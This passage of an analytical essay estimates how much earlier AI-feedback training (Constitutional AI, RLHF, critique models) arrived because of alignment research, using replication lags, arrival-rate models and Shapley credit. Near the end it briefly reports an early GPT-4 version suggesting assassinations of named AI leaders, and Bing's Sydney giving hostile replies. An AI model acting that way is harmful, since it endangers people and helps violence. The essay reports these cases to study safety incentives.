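A more recent example might suggest that competitors catch up within weeks. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model 69 days later, and Alibaba followed about a week after that. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek published the full model, R1, with a paper explaining its training. Moonshot published a report on a similar model, Kimi k1.5, the same day.

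None of these gaps is a lead in the sense used here, because all three companies knew about o1. OpenAI had hidden the model's full reasoning and most of its training method, but had revealed that it used reinforcement learning and that results kept improving with more training and more time spent on each answer. Anyone deciding whether to spend millions of dollars on the same approach therefore knew it could work.

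A team copying a technique has to make it work but, unlike an independent team, doesn't first have to decide that the idea is worth trying. How quickly teams copy a technique is therefore a rough guide to how much engineering it takes. Even this can be misleading, because some copiers had a head start. DeepSeek, for example, had published the reinforcement learning algorithm it used for R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1 was released.

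In March 2022, Zelikman's team trained a model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning led to the right answer. OpenAI announced o1 two and a half years later. The delay shows that years can pass before anyone produces a convincing version of a technique, even if others then copy it within a few months. It doesn't show that the idea was hard to think of, because some of that time went into building stronger models.

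*AlpacaFarm* appeared five months after Anthropic's paper on Constitutional AI, and Google's study of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) appeared nine months after it. Both teams had read Anthropic's paper, so these gaps measure how quickly people followed it rather than how long they would have taken to develop AI-feedback training without it.

### How much weight the cases can bear

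The table separates the first experiments with comparisons from the later work with deep networks. The starting dates are debatable, especially for the older techniques.

| Technique | Feasible from | First use | Next independent version | Wait | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from comparisons | 1995 | September 2011 | September 2011 | 16 years | None |
| Human feedback with deep networks | Early 2015 | June 2017 | September 2017, probably | Over 2 years | 3 months |
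| Learned rewards for summaries | October 2018 | September 2019 | September 2019 | 11 months | 2 weeks |
| Instruction tuning | June 2020 | January 2021 | April 2021 (small model) or September 2021 (large) | 7 months | 3–8 months |
| Learned rewards for translation | 2007 | 2018 | Unclear | 11 years | Unknown |
| Distillation | Unclear | 2000 or earlier | Unclear | Unknown | Unknown |
| Self-training | Unclear | 1960s | Unclear | Unknown | Unknown |

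The four known leads range from zero to eight months and average about three, using the longer figure for instruction tuning. If the four cases were independent and shared one constant arrival rate, they would be consistent with a true average between about one and 11 months.

That range is too narrow, because the techniques with unknown leads could change it a lot. If Buciluă's group came up with distillation without knowing about the paper from 2000, the lead would be six years, which alone would raise the average from three months to about 17 months. The known cases also aren't fully independent. In three of the four, one of the two groups included OpenAI staff, and Christiano and Amodei worked on both the 2017 RLHF paper and the 2019 study of summaries.

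Those three cases are still useful because each compares alignment researchers with a team that had other motives. The alignment researchers were three months ahead with deep networks and three to eight months ahead with instruction tuning, but two weeks behind with summaries. Such small gaps make it hard to believe that only people worried about advanced AI would have tried these techniques. The full RLHF pipeline is evidence for the opposite view, because other labs apparently left it alone for more than three years after OpenAI had published working code.

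A reasonable starting guess is therefore a lead of a few weeks to a year for a simple technique that several teams are equipped to try. There is a real chance of a lead of several years if the technique is expensive to build or its benefits are unclear. Six techniques are too few to show whether the typical lead is three months or 18 months.

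## Estimating how much sooner AI feedback came

One way to estimate how much sooner AI feedback came is to count the months until the next independent version, as with the similar techniques above. This gives no clear answer for AI preference labels, because every other team known to have trained a chatbot on a model's preferences published after Anthropic did and had read Anthropic's paper by then.

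### When everybody has read the original

Taken at face value, the dates suggest that AI feedback came three months sooner if OpenAI's training of GPT-4 counts as the next version, and nine months sooner if only Google's study of RLAIF counts. These gaps underestimate the effect if Anthropic's paper helped the other teams start sooner, and overestimate it if the paper led a close rival to change its plans. The dates don't show which of these errors was larger.

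Commenters ran into the same problem in *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong about discoveries that nobody else was close to making. One pointed out that such discoveries are hard to confirm unless other scientists ignored them for a long time. Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance were ignored until several scientists rediscovered them decades later, so his lead is easy to measure, but the commenter doubts that his work had much effect on the course of science. Other researchers took up Albert Einstein's and Claude Shannon's ideas much faster, and any close rivals may never have had a chance to publish. Constitutional AI resembles these cases more than Mendel's.

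Counting months works for the parts of AI feedback that somebody had finished before Constitutional AI was published in December 2022. Microsoft's team was training on GPT-3's labels in 2021, and Kwon's group was using GPT-3 to reward small programs by September 2022, so Constitutional AI can't have made either happen sooner. For the other parts, one has to estimate how likely other teams were to develop them.

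### An arrival rate that jumps with GPT-4

An arrival rate makes this possible without a second date. Let λ(*t*) be the rate at which other teams would produce the technique, *t* years after December 2022. The chance that nobody has yet produced it is

*S*(*t*) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(*u*) d*u*)

and the expected delay is the area under that curve:

expected delay = ∫₀^∞ *S*(*t*) d*t*

A month adds to the delay only if the technique is still missing, so the integral adds up the months, each weighted by the chance that it is still missing then. If the rate λ is constant, the result is 1/λ. At a rate of 3 a year, the average wait is four months, and in any month when the technique is still missing, there is about a 22% chance that somebody develops it.

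A constant rate would be unrealistic because GPT-4 gave many more teams a good enough grader. If the rate is 0.3 a year until GPT-4's release, a quarter of a year after Constitutional AI, and 3 a year from then on, the months before the release contribute (1 − e^(−0.3 × 0.25)) / 0.3 = 0.24 years. The technique has a 93% chance of still being missing when GPT-4 comes out, and the average wait from then is a third of a year, which adds 0.31 years. The total is 0.55 years, or about 6.6 months.

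| Scenario | Expected delay | Even odds by | Still missing after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 a year, then 3 a year after GPT-4 | 6.6 months | 5.5 months | 0.5% |
| 0.3 a year, then 1 a year after GPT-4 | 14 months | 10.4 months | 16% |
| RLHF a year late, then 3 a year | 16 months | 14.8 months | 5% |

In the first two scenarios, the delay depends almost entirely on the rate after GPT-4's release. Cutting that rate from 3 to 1 per year more than doubles the delay. The rate before the release has little effect because that period is short. In the first scenario, the delay would be 7 months if nobody could have produced the technique before GPT-4, and 5.8 months if the early rate had been 1 per year.

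The third scenario supposes that RLHF became available only in December 2023 and that AI feedback had to wait for it. That year of waiting accounts for 12 of the 16 months, and the rate afterward accounts for the other four.

None of these rates was measured. The leads for similar techniques averaged about three months, which would mean 4 a year, and the slow end of the plausible range was 11 months, or roughly 1 a year. The jump at GPT-4's release is also a simplification, but there is good reason to think even highly motivated teams had to wait for better models. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalls that in mid-2017 Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, helped him build a prototype of RLHF for language models. The prototype used an older kind of network and didn't look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had planned to finish a language-model version in the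 first half of 2018, a schedule he now considers about two and a half times too optimistic.

Uncertainty about the rate makes the expected delay longer. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the first scenario is right and a 10% chance that companies would have been content with filtering, in which case the rate after GPT-4 would have been only 0.2 a year and the delay would average almost five years. The overall average is then about 12 months, although the technique would still probably have arrived within six. Two people with the same beliefs may therefore give different answers, "about six months" and "about a year", because one is giving the typical delay and the other the average.

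### Estimates for each part

The table gives a range for how many months later a working version of each part of AI feedback would have come in each of the three counterfactual worlds. These ranges are judgments based on the dates and rates above, and some of the true values could easily lie outside them.

| Part | Without Constitutional AI | Without oversight research | Without alignment research |
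|---|---|---|---|
| Model-graded data | 0 | 0 | 0–6 |
| A model as reward | 0–3 | 3–12 | 6–30 |
| AI preference labels in RLHF | 0–9 | 6–18 | 12–36 |
| Harmlessness training from written principles | 6–36 | 12–48 | 24–60 |
| Critique to help human graders | 0 | 12–48 | 12–60 |

Model-graded data would have come at about the same time in all three worlds. Microsoft's researchers got useful labels from the original GPT-3 and cited no alignment research. The last column includes a short delay because developers may not have trusted a model to sort chatbot answers until graders followed instructions better, an improvement that came partly from InstructGPT.

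GPT-4 was the first known chatbot to learn directly from a prompted model's scores. OpenAI may have built the graders that produced those scores before Constitutional AI came out, so the paper may not have sped this up at all. Without oversight research, Kwon's group would still have shown that a prompted model can supply rewards, and OpenAI would still have had staff building model-graded tests. Connecting the two could plausibly have taken a few months to a year. Without any alignment research, chatbots might not have had a reinforcement learning pipeline that could use a grader's scores.

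For AI preference labels, the estimate in the first column again depends on what OpenAI would have done. If it would have used GPT-4's corrections as comparison data anyway, Constitutional AI brought the technique forward by at most three months. If not, the first scenario's estimate of 6.6 months applies. Weighting the two cases equally gives an average of at most five months. The range extends to nine months because OpenAI's procedure covered only invented details, and a more general version might have taken longer.

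Oversight research as a whole probably mattered more, since many of the people most likely to try AI feedback came from it. The first two scenarios, at 6.6 and 14 months, are reasonable guesses for a world without that research. The range extends to 18 months because outside teams in 2022 had found cheaper ways to select data and might have stayed with them.

Without alignment research, how much later AI feedback would have arrived depends mainly on how late RLHF would have been. A one-year delay in RLHF implies a 16-month delay in AI feedback, and a two-year delay implies 28 months. These figures assume that AI feedback could only follow RLHF, which may be wrong. Christiano mentions in the comments on his post that he and his colleagues had discussed a future in which AI could predict people's judgments so well that nobody would need to collect new ones. If somebody had invented RLHF in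 late 2023, with GPT-4 already on sale, they might have used AI labels from the start. AI feedback would then have arrived 12 months late, the bottom of the range.

Written principles are difficult to date because they come in two forms. Even without Constitutional AI, detailed rules would have come almost immediately, since OpenAI was grading GPT-4's refusals against them by March 2023. The range in the table is for a short list of general principles, which OpenAI's researchers still thought too vague in 2024. DeepMind might have moved faster because it already had Sparrow's rules. Without oversight research, neither Constitutional AI nor Sparrow would exist, and companies would have had little reason to go beyond the instructions they gave their labelers.

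Models that write critiques to help human graders would have arrived just as early without Constitutional AI, because Saunders and colleagues had tested them by mid-2022. They would have arrived much later without oversight research. If other teams would have produced such models at a rate of 0.1 a year until GPT-4's release and 0.5 a year afterward, the expected delay is about 31 months. The higher rate reflects that companies paying experts to grade difficult code began to have a use for these models after GPT-4. It is little more than a guess, since the best-known later example, CriticGPT, also came from oversight researchers.

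### A world without safety-minded labs

An online thought experiment about a "quiet AGI timeline" (AGI means artificial general intelligence) removes more than alignment research. It supposes that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never existed and that almost nobody took the risks of advanced AI seriously. In this scenario, Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese companies sell language models as unglamorous cloud services. They collect few human preferences because collecting them is expensive, and they leave customers to deal with offensive output. Models trained with as much computing power as GPT-3.5 arrive only in 2025. A year later, researchers find that training on human preferences reduces customer complaints, and vendors start selling it as a way to make models more predictable.

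A story like this exposes an assumption about cost, though it can't show what would have happened. If companies avoid human preferences because they are expensive, they have a strong reason to get preferences from a model instead. In this world, strong models arrive late, so AI feedback might too, but it might still come before RLHF is widely used.

People also disagree about how late strong models would be. One reader of the thought experiment guessed that without the best-known early writers on AI risk, progress by 2025 would have been only six months to a year behind. If GPT-4 arrives a year late and the first scenario's rates hold, the expected delay to AI feedback is about 15 months, all but three of which come before the model's release. So if the safety-minded labs brought AI feedback forward by a year, they may have done it mostly by building better models sooner, which is not the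 contribution that defenders of oversight research have in mind.

### What an earlier date is worth

People who agree on the size of the acceleration can still disagree about whether it mattered. Christiano argued in his post that RLHF was "increasingly overdetermined", so his work on it had done little to speed up dangerous AI. A commenter replied that if others would have done the work anyway, it had been neutral, and if not, it had been harmful, because RLHF made AI systems more useful and so hastened more powerful ones.

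Christiano answered, "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters." By the commenter's logic, he wrote, scaling up language models would be neutral too, since somebody would have done it eventually. He thinks most work in science and engineering matters mainly because it changes when things happen. And if nobody else would have developed RLHF, one would still have to weigh its harms against its benefits.

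Christiano's argument is stronger. The commenter treats replaceability as all or nothing, but the estimates above are all lengths of time. Christiano's answer applies to the harm as well as the benefit, though, so he needs a separate reason to think that the benefit was larger. He argues that early work on RLHF let researchers start sooner on harder problems and gave companies a method with an adjustable reward in place of cruder fixes. He also thinks the harm was very small. He "wildly" guesses that from 2017 to 2020 his work sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

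He also concedes that most of the work meant to follow RLHF, including debate, didn't go well with GPT-3 and seems to have started working only with later models. He had expected it to work with models roughly a hundred times smaller than it needed. The researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime. The same objection applies to AI feedback. If it arrived a year early but the research that built on it had to wait for stronger models, much of that year did little to help anyone supervise those models.

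The value of making a discovery sooner depends on whether later discoveries build on it. The question that opened *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* gives the pessimistic view that a discovery probably had little impact if somebody else would soon have made it. One reply gives a hypothetical example in which science makes one important discovery a year, each depends on the one before, and each is worth $1 billion a year. Someone who makes 2025's discovery in 2024 also moves every later discovery forward, so the world gains $1 billion every year for as long as the sequence lasts. If nothing else depends on the discovery, the world gains $1 billion only once.

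AI feedback falls somewhere in between. Later training methods based on rubrics needed it, but they also needed models good enough to apply a rubric. Developing AI feedback sooner therefore brought those methods forward only if it would otherwise have arrived after such models did.

Estimates of investment need a similar correction for timing. The commenter who disputed Christiano's account of RLHF estimated that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to $10 billion of extra investment in AI, most of it due to RLHF. Christiano thought it more reasonable to estimate how much investment had moved forward in time, and by how long. Spending $10 billion six months early has a much smaller effect than adding $10 billion that nobody would otherwise have spent.

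### Dividing credit between teams

Christiano also objected that if one gives ChatGPT $10 billion of credit, and does the same for GPT-3, Google's decisions and every other plausible cause, the effects add up to far more than the total. Someone else in the discussion replied that this isn't always a mistake. If a company needed both of its founders, it would not exist if either had been missing, so their separate effects add up to twice the company's value.

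The opposite happens when either of two people would have been enough. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of Newton and Leibniz. Without either man, the world would still have had calculus from the other. Each man's counterfactual credit, meaning the value of the world with him minus its value without him, is therefore zero, even though the two of them invented calculus.

The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule that avoids this result. Imagine the contributors arriving one at a time, in every possible order. Credit each with whatever they add on arrival, then take the average. For two teams that could each produce a technique worth 1, there are only two orders:

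| Order of arrival | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 1 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

The rule works the same way for blame. Sempere imagines ten people who each release a copy of GPT-2. The first release does 10 million units of damage, and the others add none. No one person makes any difference, because the other nine would have released theirs anyway. Under Shapley's rule, each is responsible for 1 million units.

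Anthropic's case is less symmetrical, because a second team would have developed AI feedback later. Suppose the technique is worth one unit a month for the 48 months from December 2022 to December 2026, and the second team would have had it after 6.6 months. Anthropic alone would have produced 48 units, the other team alone 41.4, and the two together 48. Anthropic's counterfactual credit is therefore 6.6 units and the other team's is zero. Shapley's rule gives Anthropic (48 + 6.6) / 2 = 27.3 units and the other team 20.7. Crediting the second team for a technique it never had to invent seems odd as history, but reasonable as a measure of how much the result depended on there being people able to develop it.

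A weakness of the rule here is that the shares depend on who counts as a separate contributor. If Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and one outside group could each have produced AI feedback at the same time, each gets a quarter, so oversight research at the three labs gets three quarters in total. If oversight research counts as a single contributor, it gets half. Nothing in the history of AI feedback shows which way of counting is right.

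Shapley's rule can also be a poor guide to what a team should do next. The forum post *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls it the "indisputably correct" way to think about shared efforts, but commenters objected. If rivals have already committed to a project and will certainly succeed, another team adds nothing and should work on something else, even though the rule would give it a share of the credit. The rule makes more sense while every team is still deciding what to work on.

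The post uses the example of three teams developing COVID-19 vaccines. Once all three had succeeded, each seemed to have made almost no counterfactual difference. But if each team had an independent 50% chance of success beforehand, each had a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed, and there was an 87.5% chance that at least one would. Shapley's rule divides the 87.5% equally, giving each team about 29%. Anthropic was in a similar position in 2022. It couldn't know whether OpenAI would soon train GPT-4 on the model's own judgments, so the project could have been a good bet even if it ended up saving only a few weeks.

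### Whether companies would supply safety anyway

On either way of counting, alignment research deserves less credit for making chatbots less harmful, and less blame for making them more profitable, because other capable teams could have developed AI feedback. Some people would find this encouraging. If companies would soon have adopted AI feedback without any alignment research, the market would have produced at least one safety technique and may produce others.

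In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) accept part of this argument. Alignment work often makes AI systems more useful as well as safer, and developers have strong reasons to pay for usefulness, so governments and charities that fund such work may just be paying for what companies would have done anyway. They recommend that public money go to work that reduces large risks without adding much to a product's appeal. By that standard, plain AI preference labels would have been a poor choice for a charity to fund in 2022, and critics that help human graders would have been a better one.

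The estimates for each part seem to fit this pattern, with shorter delays for the parts that save the most money than for those that help people supervise difficult work. But this is weak support, because the estimates already assume that companies pursue whatever saves them money.

It is also doubtful whether AI feedback counts as a safety technique. It is a cheap way to train a model towards whatever the grader rewards. Anthropic used it for harmlessness, while DeepSeek used it to improve answers in general. RLHF is ambiguous in the same way. Guest and colleagues describe an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be as helpful as possible but not yet to be harmless. When a tester posed as an anti-AI radical, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and gave names and reasons. OpenAI never planned to release that version, but it shows that a company can have the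 technique and not yet have used it for safety.

Companies have a commercial reason to prevent failures that customers can see. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, became notorious for its hostile replies. The commenter who had disputed Christiano's account of RLHF thought Sydney showed what a chatbot was like without RLHF, and predicted that Microsoft would need the technique to fix it. Others thought Microsoft had just trained it badly, since earlier models without RLHF didn't repeat themselves the way Sydney did. In both accounts, Microsoft had an obvious problem and a strong reason to solve it, so some kind of harmlessness training would plausibly have followed within a year or two, whoever invented it.

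The same incentive is much weaker for dangers that are rare, hard to measure or likely to fall mostly on other people. Guest and colleagues give three reasons why companies would neglect these dangers. Competition discourages spending on anything that doesn't help a company stay ahead, progress on safety is harder to see than progress on usefulness, and a developer keeps much of the profit from a system but suffers only part of the harm from a disaster. They also describe a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to release it but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. Cheap AI feedback could push a system into that valley by removing its visible faults first.

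Nielsen (2025) goes further in *ASI existential risk*, calling technical alignment work largely "market-supplied safety" and arguing that it speeds up the development of superhuman AI. He also argues that too little is done on problems companies have no reason to fund, such as stopping the spread of dangerous technologies. He fears that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely.

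Nielsen's two claims are in tension, because the more certain it is that the market would have supplied a technique, the less any researcher can have hastened disaster by supplying it first. He could reply, as Christiano did, that doing things sooner matters, and that hundreds of small accelerations add up. But the acceleration he could attribute to oversight research is probably between six and 18 months for AI preference labels, which are one of the many techniques a company needs to build a powerful model.
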